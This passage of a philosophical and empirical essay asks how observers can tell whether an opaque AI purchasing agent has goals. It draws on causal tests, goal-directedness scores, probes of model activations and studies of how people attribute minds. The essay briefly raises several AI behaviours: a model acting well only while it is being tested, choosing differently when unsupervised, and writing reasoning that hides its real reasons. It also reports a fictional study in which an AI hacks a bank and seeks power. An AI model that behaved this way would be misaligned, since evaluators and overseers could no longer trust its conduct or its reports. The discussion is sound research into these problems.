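A system can therefore follow rules at a lower level and still adapt at a higher one. If it couldn't, nothing governed by fixed laws of nature could learn, and that might include us. But the ability to adapt gives little support to the claim that learning software is an agent. If Zadeh was right that every system adapts to something, then adapting at some level doesn't distinguish agents from other systems. A river adapts its bed to the flow of water, but few people would call it an agent for that reason.

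### How much of agency depends on opacity

By Floridi and Sanders's criteria, a system can count as an agent relative to one set of observables and not relative to another, and secrecy can determine which set a person can use. Someone who has only the record of games is right to call the matchbox machine an agent at that level, and won't need to correct that judgment later.

It does not show that opening a box turns an agent into something else. The machine was an agent relative to a series of games, even for Michie, who had filled the boxes himself, and it was not an agent relative to the beads and the written rules, even for an opponent who had never looked inside. Opening the boxes changes neither verdict and only lets the opponent reach the second one too. Michie could equally have ignored the beads and judged the machine by its results.

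The claim that opacity makes a system an agent needs the further premise that the right level for a person is the one the vendor has left open to them. This premise is sensible advice for someone who has to make a judgement today. As an account of what an agent is, though, it oddly implies that a vendor could turn a program into an agent relative to its customers by withdrawing the source code, even though the program would run exactly as before.

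The result also depends on treating a change of rules as a mark of agency only while its cause is hidden. Other accounts of agency don't have this condition. On Dennett's account, a chess program can remain an intentional system even for an engineer who has read its code. On Davidson's account, reading the code might be how someone first discovers a belief and a desire that caused an order. Under both accounts, a system isn't an agent just because its workings are hidden, though hiding them can keep people from noticing that it is one.

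Finally, none of the three criteria mentions goals. Floridi left them out deliberately, saying that one could easily add goal-directed behaviour to the observables but that this would overload the analysis. A system can therefore meet all three criteria without acting towards any goal. If a learnt tendency towards higher spending caused the switch to more expensive coffee, that tendency will affect next month's orders whether or not the vendor publishes the code.

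## Testing a closed system for goals

A learnt tendency to spend more would show up in the purchasing agent's orders, so the office manager has some chance of detecting it from outside. The manager can watch what the agent buys, or change its circumstances and see whether its orders change. An engineer with access to the model can also look at what it computes.

### Why watching is not enough

Suppose the agent has bought the same expensive coffee every week since March. The brand is also the best reviewed, comes from a partner company and appears at the top of the page. The agent's goal could therefore be to spend more, buy the best-reviewed coffee, favour the partner or take whatever is listed first. Another year of identical orders would not show which, since each goal would lead to the same purchases.

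Stranger goals fit too, such as a reward of zero, which fits all behaviour, or a reward for placing exactly the recorded orders. Preferring simple goals that predict something rules these out, but the plausible candidates remain.

A system with no goal can also behave like one that has a goal. Suppose a technician makes a table of every situation the agent met and the order it placed in each. If the same situations came up again, the table would give the same orders. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make a similar point about a rock that is the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock is "accidentally optimal" for reducing the flow of water, so an observer who considers only what it does might think that reducing the flow is its goal.

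A lookup table fails in new situations because it has no row for them. A table with a row for every situation would pass, but nobody could build one. If the system receives one of ten possible messages at each of 100 steps, there are 10^100 possible histories, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So a system that copes well with situations nobody listed in advance isn't working from a stored list, although it may still be following a simple rule.

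### Changing what an action achieves

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is the rule a system uses to turn observations into actions. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, for example, would change that price if it learnt that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

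The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses to go right, its probability of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses to go left, the probability is 0.3.

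Now the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that, with probability 0.75, the mouse slides the opposite way from the one it chooses. The chances of reaching the cheese by choosing left and right swap, so a mouse that is after the cheese will start choosing left. A clockwork mouse that always turns right did as well as the real one before the change, but it will keep turning right.

The same method can distinguish a final goal from a means to it. Suppose the experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to getting the cheese.

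The system must have some way to learn about the change. An experimenter can tell a person, but a mouse may need many trials to learn it. If a system fails the test, it may have no goal, or it may not have learned about the change.

The heating timer clearly fails the test. If an engineer rewires the boiler so that it cools the house, the timer still switches it on at six. The thermostat also fails. When it is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17, it turns the rewired boiler on, and it leaves the boiler on as the room cools to 16. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an existing thermostat is not an agent.

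Under the definition in "Discovering Agents", a thermostat counts as an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. Designers who knew that the heater would cool the room would have built a different thermostat. The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The finished policy usually doesn't adapt, because its developers have frozen it, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. According to the paper, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

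For the thermostat this is true but not very informative, since the people in the process do the adapting, and the timer and its manufacturer together would also pass. The test is more useful when no person chose the behaviour. The vendor, unlike the manager, could retrain the purchasing agent with a reward for smaller bills and see whether the expensive coffee disappeared. If it did, the original training would be a good place to look for the cause.

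The manager can, however, swap two product codes in a test copy of the shop, so that an order for the expensive coffee brings the cheap one, and vice versa. The confirmation messages show which coffee was bought. The Monday script would go on sending its usual code. If the purchasing agent changes codes to keep getting the same coffee as before, it is responding to what its orders bring about. Its weights are frozen, like those of any finished policy, but it reads the confirmations as it works and can act on them.

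*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its notion of "functional agency" on the same causal definition. One condition for functional agency is that the system can represent how actions relate to outcomes. Changing codes after the swap would be some evidence of such a representation, even to someone who couldn't see inside the system.

### Three explanations of the coffee

Swapping the codes shows whether the agent's orders depend on their results, but not which results matter to it. Two further changes to the test shop are enough to separate the three explanations of the switch in March:

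| Explanation | Original page | Brand moved to the bottom | Prices swapped, same positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions favour the partner | Partner's brand | Partner's brand | Partner's brand |
| Tendency towards higher spending | Partner's brand | Partner's brand | Other brand |
| Takes the first item listed | Partner's brand | Other brand | Partner's brand |

Watching didn't help because the first column of results is the same in every row. A preference for well-reviewed coffee would produce the same results as a preference for the partner, so telling the two apart requires another change, such as swapping the reviews.

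The manager would need to repeat each trial because, as Perrier and Bennett (2025) point out in *Position*, language models can give different outputs to the same request, and small changes of wording can greatly alter what they do. Perrier and Bennett conclude that agents built on such models struggle to meet any criterion of agency. That conclusion is too sweeping, because a preference may be stable even when individual answers vary. If the agent chose the more expensive brand in 45 of 50 trials, across many wordings and both price arrangements, the other five would hardly matter. But a preference that appeared under only one wording would be weak evidence of a goal.

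Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system, but only under strong assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to each change. A real system might pursue its goal clumsily. The results also depend on what the investigator records. If the agent were aiming for the vendor's commission, but the manager recorded only the size of the bill, higher spending would look like the final goal. Behavioural evidence is weaker still when models can detect signs of a test, since a system with unwanted goals could behave well only while being assessed.

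### A key without a door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. The model had to move one step at a time through a grid to a goal square. It had ten attempts at each of 300 random grids, which varied in size and number of walls. It made more wrong moves on larger grids and on those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just favouring one direction.

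In the next test, a locked door blocked the way, and the key was elsewhere in the grid. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. These runs alone can't show whether it fetched the key to open the door or because it tends to go to keys.

When the door was removed, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another layout with two equally short routes, the model took the one with the useless key in 67% of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key.

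So the model mostly treated the key as a means, but keys also attracted it for reasons unrelated to the task. A yes-or-no verdict on whether it had the goal would miss this. It also matters whether the model can do the task at all. Arghal and colleagues note that a system that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal.

### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It is based on Dennett's idea that attributing a goal to a system is justified when it helps predict the system's behaviour. A system scores highly for a goal if assuming it pursues that goal predicts its choices much better than assuming it chooses at random.

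The supposition has to allow for incompetence, because an agent can pursue a goal badly. They therefore construct a whole family of models, one for each level of success that a system could have. Each model is as random as it can be while still achieving its level of success, so it assumes nothing else about the system. The score uses whichever model predicts best:

MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

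- **m** is a model from the family, and m(d | s) is the probability it gives to action d in situation s.
- **n** is the number of available actions, so 1/n is the probability of each under random choice.
- **Σ** adds up the results for all the decisions in the task.
- **E** averages over what the system actually does.

Suppose the purchasing agent chooses between two equally good teas. The goal is to save money, so the cheaper tea scores +1 and the other −1. In each model, the agent picks the cheaper tea with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), where β measures how reliably it pursues the goal. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows the probability that it picks the cheaper tea approaches 1.

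If the agent picks the cheaper tea 90% of the time, the best model also gives that choice a probability of 90%, which requires β = log 3, or about 1.1. The model's average log-probability is 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1, or −0.325. Random choice gives log 0.5, or −0.693, so the difference is 0.368 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

| How often it picks the cheaper tea | Best goal model | Random choice | Score in nats |
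|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.325 | −0.693 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.693 | 0.69 |

The score measures evidence, so it adds up across choices. Ten such choices at 90% give about 3.7 nats, which typically makes the record about 40 times as likely under the goal as under chance.

An agent that always picked the *more expensive* tea would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since consistently doing badly is no more likely to be an accident than consistently doing well, but they mention the option of giving such systems a negative score. A manager worried about overspending should use that option, because thrifty and wasteful agents can otherwise get the same score.

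One test of the measure used a simulated grid where a program tries to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. The program scored 2.4 for the intended goal when it moved at random 10% of the time, and 0.2 when it did so half the time. Making the task easier also lowered the score. For a program that always moved in the best way, widening the goal from one square to three reduced the score from 37.8 to 16.8, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the program is pursuing the goal.

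An investigator can also use the measure to search for an unknown goal by scoring many candidates and taking the highest score. The investigator has to choose which outcomes those candidates may concern. Any system that always responds in the same way gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues warn against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. If the investigator leaves out the outcome the system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low.

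The thermostat shows how this measure differs from the causal definition. It gets the full 0.69 for each decision because it always turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm, but Kenton and colleagues say it is not an agent. If someone rewires the boiler to cool the room, the thermostat makes the worst choice every time. Its unsigned score stays at 0.69, but its signed score falls to −0.69, which shows that it hasn't adapted. MacDermott and colleagues suggest applying their measure after such interventions, but leave this extension to later work.

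### The same score with or without a supervisor

The formula has no term for human involvement. Suppose a trainee buyer picks the cheaper of two teas 90% of the time while a manager approves every purchase. The trainee scores 0.37. If the manager stops checking and the trainee's choices stay the same, the trainee works with far less human involvement but still scores 0.37. The Monday script runs with nobody watching, but it always orders the same brand. If the two brands alternate in being cheaper, the script picks the cheaper one half the time and scores zero.

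In the log of 1,000 purchases, the agent bought the same things with and without the approval rule, so its score for any goal would be the same in both cases. Agency, as this test measures it, can therefore stay constant while operational autonomy changes. The test can be run without access to the weights.

The tester must score what the agent proposes, not what the firm buys. If the manager replaces every expensive tea the agent proposes with the cheaper one, the firm's purchases look thrifty partly because of the manager.

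If a supervisor replaces only some of the expensive proposals, the agent's own score doesn't change. MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the value of the outcomes leaves the score the same, and occasional corrections only shrink the difference that a proposal makes to the bill. If the supervisor replaces all of them, the proposals make no difference to the bill, and a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. Complete supervision therefore removes the evidence of the agent's goal, even though the agent may be choosing exactly as before.

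An agent might also choose differently when it knows that nobody will check, which could change its score. The manager would want to know this, so it makes sense to calculate the score separately for approved and unapproved purchases.

### Mice without cheese

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They change the mouse example to make such measures fail.

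Rajcic and Søgaard say that random and optimal behaviour are indistinguishable in three versions of the mouse-and-cheese example. In the first, there is no cheese, so no route is better than any other, and a mouse that is searching looks the same as one that is wandering. In the second, a stone that cannot move replaces the mouse. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

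Rajcic and Søgaard argue from the missing cheese that the definition is too permissive, because any system would count as directed towards things outside its influence. This is mistaken if we read the score as evidence. They acknowledge that the score would be zero, and MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. But the examples do show that a zero score can't distinguish a hungry mouse with no cheese from a stone. Similarly, a manager who tested the purchasing agent in a shop with only one brand of coffee would learn nothing about its preferences.

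Rajcic and Søgaard describe a partial remedy by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who first measure what a system can do and then compare its behaviour with the best it could achieve with those abilities. This helps to distinguish unwillingness from inability, except when the system's surroundings give it no choice.

Their objection about precision is harder to answer. An experimenter can offer a mouse different foods at different times to test whether it wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now, or just something to eat, but there will always be a finer distinction that nobody has tested. Similarly, the purchasing agent might aim for a low bill, a low bill this month, or a bill low enough to avoid complaints. In practice, the manager needs only the distinctions that affect a decision. It is worth testing whether the agent would overspend in a month when nobody reads the bill, but probably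 not whether it would treat a bill in euros differently.

They also put two mice in the same grid. If the mice compete, what one should do depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends in turn on what the other expects. The calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The purchasing agent could face a similar problem if the shop's software adjusted prices in response to its orders. This seriously limits calculating an exact score, but the manager could still compare orders from a shop with fixed prices.

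Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system. They would prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations, without first assuming that a goal inside each one causes its behaviour. Such simulations would be useful, but even if the conclusion is right, the scores still depend on how the system behaves. Once the manager has chosen the two teas and the goal of saving money, the agent won't get a high score if it picks the cheaper tea only half the time, whatever result the manager wants.

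### Adaptation as a minimum requirement

It may be easier to show that a system lacks agency than that it has it. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose a condition that every agent must meet, without claiming that everything that meets it is an agent. They object to judging by behaviour alone because very different mechanisms can produce the same performance, and because a capable system can perform badly, as when the best poker player at the table loses through bad luck.

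Their condition concerns how a system processes information:

- A Class I system reacts to its present input and has no memory.
- A Class II system has an internal state, so earlier inputs affect its response, but a fixed rule governs how they do so.
- A Class III system changes the rule itself as a result of its own past activity.

Under this proposal, only Class III systems can be agents. At time t, a Class III system applies its current rule T_t to the input I_t and produces the output R_t = T_t[I_t], plus some noise. The next rule depends on the current rule and the output, so T_(t+1) = G(T_t, R_t).

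Kagan and colleagues show how to look for the difference between autonomy and agency from outside a system. They simulated three devices, applied a regularly varying input to each, and plotted output against input. A simple thermostatic switch produced two fixed lines. A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltages, traced the same loop repeatedly, a sign of memory. When they added a mechanism that adjusted the memristor's sensitivity in response to its own activity, the loop gradually drifted.

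The adjustable memristor meets the condition, although hardly anyone would say that it has goals. The condition is meant only to be necessary, so this doesn't refute it, but the manager learns very little when a system passes.

Applying the condition to software is harder. The purchasing agent's weights are fixed, but its file of notes changes what it buys. It belongs to Class II if the notes are part of its state, and to Class III if they are part of its rule. The same difficulty arose with the matchbox machine's beads, and Kagan and colleagues don't resolve it in their examples. They put on/off thermostats in Class I but "Bang Bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. They put recurrent neural networks in Class III, though after training these networks commonly have fixed weights and a changing internal state, much like the ordinary memristor.

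The condition also excludes systems that other accounts include. A chess program with unchanging code can search through possible moves, choose a good one and respond sensibly to positions it has never met. Dennett would call it an intentional system, but it fails the condition if its rule never changes. Someone who thinks the program should pass will doubt that this kind of adaptation is necessary.

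### Goals and beliefs together

A system's behaviour depends on its beliefs as well as its goals, which greatly limits what interventions can settle. The purchasing agent might buy expensive coffee because it aims to spend more, or because it aims to spend less and has misread the price.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) state this problem mathematically in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, which is more than any series of experiments could reveal. The theorist tries to interpret the system as perfectly rational by attributing to it a belief about what surroundings it is in and an event that counts as success. The interpretation is acceptable if no other behaviour would make success more likely in those surroundings.

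They prove that every system has at least one acceptable interpretation, although it may be trivial. For example, the theorist could define success as something no action affects. The result is stronger for deterministic systems, which always respond in the same way to the same history. Each of these systems, including the Monday script, has at least one combination of goal and surroundings, and generally many, that makes its behaviour the *only* best one.

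If a system chooses partly at random, no interpretation singles out its behaviour in this way unless the theorist compares it only with systems that share some limitation. For example, a driver who must take the second of two identical exits, but can't remember whether he has passed the first, may do best by choosing at random.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), the companion paper that contains the proofs, examines whether anyone can in principle tell agents from non-agents by checking whether their behaviour is the best for some task. The answer is no if the theorist may attribute any beliefs whatsoever to the system. For example, swapping the prices of goods wouldn't refute the theory that an agent wants to save money, because a defender of the theory could add that the agent believes every price label is false.

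MacDermott and colleagues avoid this result by giving up some of that freedom. They measure behaviour in the system's actual surroundings, and they can limit which outcomes the candidate goals are about. These restrictions are reasonable, since a theory that has to attribute a new false belief to the system after every experiment predicts nothing. But the manager should state them, because the conclusion depends on them.

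The theory also implies that an agent's behaviour can mislead an observer about its beliefs. Suppose an agent's goal is to get coffee delivered at least once, but it can't see whether a delivery has arrived. If the coffee is already there, nothing the agent does next affects whether it meets its goal, so its best plan is to act as if the coffee hasn't arrived. An observer who saw the agent order again might wrongly conclude that it was sure the first delivery had failed.

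### Looking at internal states

Evidence about what a system represents can help distinguish a mistaken belief from a different goal. Arghal and colleagues looked for such evidence in the model they had tested on grids. They used probes, small programs trained to read a particular piece of information from a model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while handling an input.

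The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several steps long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with these maps. The maps also help explain mistakes, which a record of moves alone can't do. If a move is wrong on the real grid but right on the model's own map, the model probably misjudged where things were, and the mistake is not evidence that it lacked the goal.

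A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Recovering the maps required non-linear probes, and a more flexible probe may compute part of a map itself instead of reading it from the model. Changing the internal state gives better evidence of what the model uses, for the same reason that changing prices is better than watching purchases. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier research on a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, which found that the model's internal representation of the board influenced its predictions.

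Representing a goal's location is also different from pursuing it. Arghal and colleagues told their model which square to reach, so they knew what to look for. An engineer who probed the purchasing agent might find that it represents which coffee is more expensive, but a thrifty agent and a wasteful one would both need that information. To find the preference, the engineer would have to change the represented price and see which way the agent's choice moved.

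Rajcic and Søgaard are more pessimistic about looking inside. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learnt. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that this is because very different weights can serve the same goal. The experiment is good evidence that we can have a network's weights without understanding them, but it doesn't show that probes of activations must fail. Sorting data into two groups is also a very limited example of having a goal.

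They add that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse might reliably find cheese while representing only something yellow. Similarly, the purchasing agent might favour a partner's products by recognising a logo, so a probe for the idea of a partner company would find nothing. To discover the connection, the engineer would also have to look at the shop.

This probing requires access that customers usually lack. Anyone can download GPT-OSS-20B and read its activations, but the purchasing agent's vendor doesn't disclose the weights. The office manager would have to ask the vendor, or an auditor with access from the vendor, to probe the system.

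### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and some vendors let customers read it. The text is much easier to understand than activations. If the purchasing agent writes that it should choose the partner's coffee, the manager has an obvious hypothesis to test.

Writing out its reasoning appears to affect what happens inside the model. Before GPT-OSS-20B reasoned, the probes could recover more about the grid's layout and the model's longer plans. Afterwards, its activations were more concentrated on the next move. Arghal and colleagues also found that the probability the model gave to its chosen move approached 100% once it had finished writing, so the choice was more or less settled by then.

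An agent's written reasoning may not give the real reasons for its choice. A model could choose a brand because of its position on the page and then write a paragraph about flavour. One way to check is to swap the positions of the partner's coffee and the other brand in the test shop. If the agent orders whichever brand is at the top and cites quality both times, position made the difference and the written reasoning left it out.

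An engineer could also edit the reasoning before the agent acts. If deleting the passage about quality, or reversing its conclusion, never changes the order, the passage probably didn't affect the choice. If the order does change, the passage had some influence, though the agent may have written it for reasons that are not in the text.

Rajcic and Søgaard mention recent studies in which researchers read the logs of language-model agents and found goals that departed from the agents' instructions. They warn that interpreting such logs by hand is highly subjective, and that it is uncertain how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use. Two people could read "the premium brand may be better for the team" in a log and disagree about whether it shows a preference for spending or concern for the staff. They could settle at least part of that disagreement by making the premium brand the cheaper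 one and running the agent again.

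## How observers misjudge systems they cannot see into

Most people who use a purchasing agent judge it by what it buys and writes, without swapping product codes in a test shop or training a probe on its activations. Their judgments can be wrong in two ways. People see goals in things that have none, especially things they can't predict, and they overlook goal-seeking in systems that don't look or move like agents.

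### Moving shapes and unpredictable gadgets

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel published a study of how people interpret a film of moving geometric shapes. Viewers tend to see the shapes as characters with motives, although the shapes have none. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) quotes Heider's later explanation that the film is "a chaos of juxtaposed items" to someone who sees only movements, but "a unified structure appears" once the viewer attributes motives to the shapes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites later research in which simple patterns of motion were enough to give an impression of goals.

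Waytz and colleagues reasoned that if people attribute minds partly to make sense of their surroundings, they should do it more with things they can't predict. They tested this first with computers. Among 49 students, those whose computers gave trouble more often were more likely to say the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52). Among another 63 students, who rated whether their computer seemed to have beliefs and desires, the correlation was 0.34. These correlations could have other causes, such as some students knowing less about computers.

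In one experiment, 32 participants rated 30 gadgets from 1 to 7 on whether each had a mind, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. One gadget was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some participants read that the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. Others read that it would do one or the other, but that the owner couldn't choose which. The average rating was 2.02 for gadgets described as unpredictable and 1.69 for those described as predictable. Participants also found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so they weren't simply rating them higher on everything.

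Both averages are near the bottom of the scale, so unpredictability made people slightly less sure that a gadget had no mind but didn't convince them that it had one. To check whether participants were only speaking figuratively, Waytz and colleagues repeated the task with 23 people in a brain scanner. Unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in a region that people use when thinking about other minds. This suggests that participants may have meant their ratings literally, but the region is also involved in processing rewards and errors.

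In another experiment, 55 museum visitors each typed ten yes-or-no questions to a robot called Asimo. The program ignored the questions and gave a fixed number of yeses and noes in random order. Visitors then rated it from 1 to 5:

| Asimo's answers | How predictable it seemed | How much mind it seemed to have |
|---|---|---|
| 5 yes, 5 no | 2.42 | 1.87 |
| 8 yes, 2 no | 2.88 | 1.57 |
| 2 yes, 8 no | 3.79 | 1.26 |

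The less predictable Asimo seemed, the more mind visitors saw in it, although the difference between the top two rows is too small to be reliable on its own. Visitors' sense of understanding how Asimo thought was about the same in all three groups. These results suggest that hidden workings encourage people to see a mind mainly when they make behaviour hard to predict. A purchasing agent that orders the same coffee every week is as opaque as one that suddenly switches brands, but it gives the manager less reason to wonder what it wants. However, Waytz and colleagues varied the machines' predictability and didn't compare people who knew the mechanism with people who didn't.

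Wanting to predict a system can also lead observers to see more of a mind in it. Sixty-three people watched the same six videos of a household robot, each of which stopped before the robot finished what it was doing. Those who earned a dollar for each correct prediction of what it would do next rated its mental qualities at an average of 2.20 out of 7, compared with 1.65 among those who made no predictions. In the last experiment, 42 people watched videos of a dog, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes. They felt better able to understand and predict the ones they had been asked to describe as if they had humanlike minds, but the experiment did not measure whether their predictions were more accurate.

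Surprise is poor evidence that a system has a goal. The museum visitors saw the most mind in the robot they found hardest to predict, whereas Dennett's intentional stance depends on successful prediction. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a system that answers at random would score zero for every goal.

### Impressions of current AI systems

Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) also link the impression of agency to unexpected behaviour. In *The Role of Agent’s Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, they suggest that people take the intentional stance to explain what a robot does, especially when the robot departs from social norms.

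Fluent language makes the impression of agency last longer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports an argument by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever about ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned its users' statements back into questions. In their view, conversation with ELIZA soon dispels the impression that it is an agent using language, but nothing in a conversation with a language model does. A lasting impression doesn't show that a language model is an agent, since a sufficiently good imitation would leave the same impression.

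People attribute fairly little agency to AI systems when researchers ask them directly. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 Americans to rate a selection from 26 entities, including 14 AI systems, on how far each could plan, work towards goals and control itself. The highest-rated AI was Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy, and it scored about level with a chicken. But a Tesla in self-driving mode scored highest of the AI systems on moral agency (how far people held it responsible), about level with a chimpanzee, while Cicero scored relatively low. Participants saw only a picture and two sentences about each entity, which may have kept the ratings down. Ladak and colleagues mention earlier research in which people rated ChatGPT's agency higher after reading three prompts and its replies.

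Questionnaires may also miss part of what people think. According to *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026), most indirect signs that someone sees a mind in a robot, such as how they expect it to behave, don't match what the person says when asked. A manager could sincerely deny that the purchasing agent has a mind and still treat it as if it were trying to break rules without being caught.

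Impressions of one capacity can also affect impressions of another. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient, both or neither. Calling the AI sentient made it seem more autonomous, and this effect was larger than the effect of autonomy on perceived sentience. An AI purchasing agent that says it is sorry may therefore seem more autonomous because it seems to have feelings, even though an apology is no evidence of autonomy.

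People seem to distinguish between a robot that wants something and one that chooses. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), the humanlike explanations that people expected for a robot's behaviour mostly mentioned perception, desire and thinking, and very few mentioned feeling or choice. Only two explanations referred to something else the robot could have done. Tests for goals depend on comparing what a system did with what it could have done, so "it wanted to" may often be just a convenient description of what happened.

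### Who caused the bank robbery?

Carro and Lagnado, in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied what people conclude after a story tells them how much an AI decided for itself. In five online experiments, British and American participants read that a widely used AI had hacked hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank. In most versions, the hack followed a conversation with a user called Henry Brown. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the losses, how much it was to blame, and how well it could have foreseen them. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without each party.

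In the opening experiment, Henry asked the AI to "generate money quickly", and it decided to hack the bank. The 50 participants rated the AI 80 on average for causing the losses, and Henry 42. The average blame ratings were 78 for the AI and 45 for Henry. These gaps are moderately large, at 0.78 and 0.66 standard deviations of the difference between each participant's two ratings.

The AI might have scored higher because it chose the crime or because it carried it out. To separate these, Carro and Lagnado gave about 160 people one of three versions in which the AI always did the hacking:

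| Version | AI as cause | Henry as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for Henry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry chose the goal and the means | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Henry chose the goal, the AI chose the means | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

When the AI rather than Henry chose the means, the AI's causal rating rose by 0.66 standard deviations and Henry's fell by 1.19. Blame shifted more, rising by 0.86 for the AI and falling by 1.36 for Henry. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference, even though the AI in that version had begun to seek power after Henry mentioned his political ambitions.

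Another 160 people read stories with the roles reversed. When the AI asked only for money and Henry decided to hack the bank, participants rated Henry 93 as a cause and the AI 27. In the earlier stories, where Henry made the vague request and the AI decided to hack the bank, the AI had scored 80 and Henry 51. Participants therefore treated the decision to rob a bank as more important when a person made it.

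Another experiment added a developer. In one version, Henry ordered the hack, and the developer had released the AI despite knowing from tests that it could suggest attacks on banks. The developer scored 78 as a cause, compared with 86 for Henry and 54 for the AI.

The remaining experiment divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When Henry had asked only for money, participants rated the tool 78 as a cause, the model 69 and Henry 25. Henry had scored 51 for the same request when the AI was undivided. Describing the AI in more detail halved his rating, even though the ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total.

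Carro and Lagnado vary only one part of agency, autonomy, and they don't mean operational autonomy by it. In all three versions in the table, Henry has a brief exchange with the AI, which then does the hacking without further human involvement. The versions differ in who chose the means and who chose the goal. The results therefore show that people assign more cause and blame to an AI when they learn that it chose the means, but not that they do so because it ran unattended. In one version of the developer story, Henry leaves the AI unsupervised while he shops for groceries, but that version also differs from the other in who chose the means and what the developer did wrong, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of supervision.

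The AI's choice of goal had no detectable effect, which is surprising because many accounts of agency give great weight to whose goal a system pursues. But with just over 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

The experiments also don't test whether people can recognise agency, because the stories presented the AI's decisions as facts. Outside an experiment, the claim that an AI made a decision might come from a vendor's press release. A company that says its software "independently decided" to do something could shift blame away from the people involved, whether or not the claim is true.

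### The recommender that nobody notices

Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, argues that people also underestimate agency, and that this can harm them. Crook describes a system by its "agential profile", meaning how far it has each of eight properties associated with agency. The main example is software that recommends videos and has learnt to maximise the time users spend watching:

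| Property | Recommender's level | Helps people recognise an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Having a body | Very low | Yes |
| Acting without a prompt | Low to moderate | Yes |
| Coordinating actions over time | Low to moderate | Yes |
| Pursuing a goal | High | Yes |
| Parts that work together | High | No |
| Learning from experience | Fairly high | No |
| Adjusting to context | Moderate to high | No |
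| Reflecting on its own goals | Very low | No |

Crook gives the recommender a low to moderate score for autonomy because it acts only when a user prompts it. But its operational autonomy is high, since no person picks the videos.

A runner who meets a growling dog sees at once that it may have plans of its own, and slows down or takes another route. Crook thinks this kind of recognition is automatic and relies mainly on the properties marked "yes". But learning, flexibility and well-coordinated parts also make an agent hard to deal with, and a recommender can have all of them without triggering that recognition. This argument has a weakness, because pursuing a goal is itself one of the signs that trigger recognition, and the recommender scores highly on it. Crook could reply that users seldom see this, because each sees a page of videos and not the steady pressure to increase viewing time.

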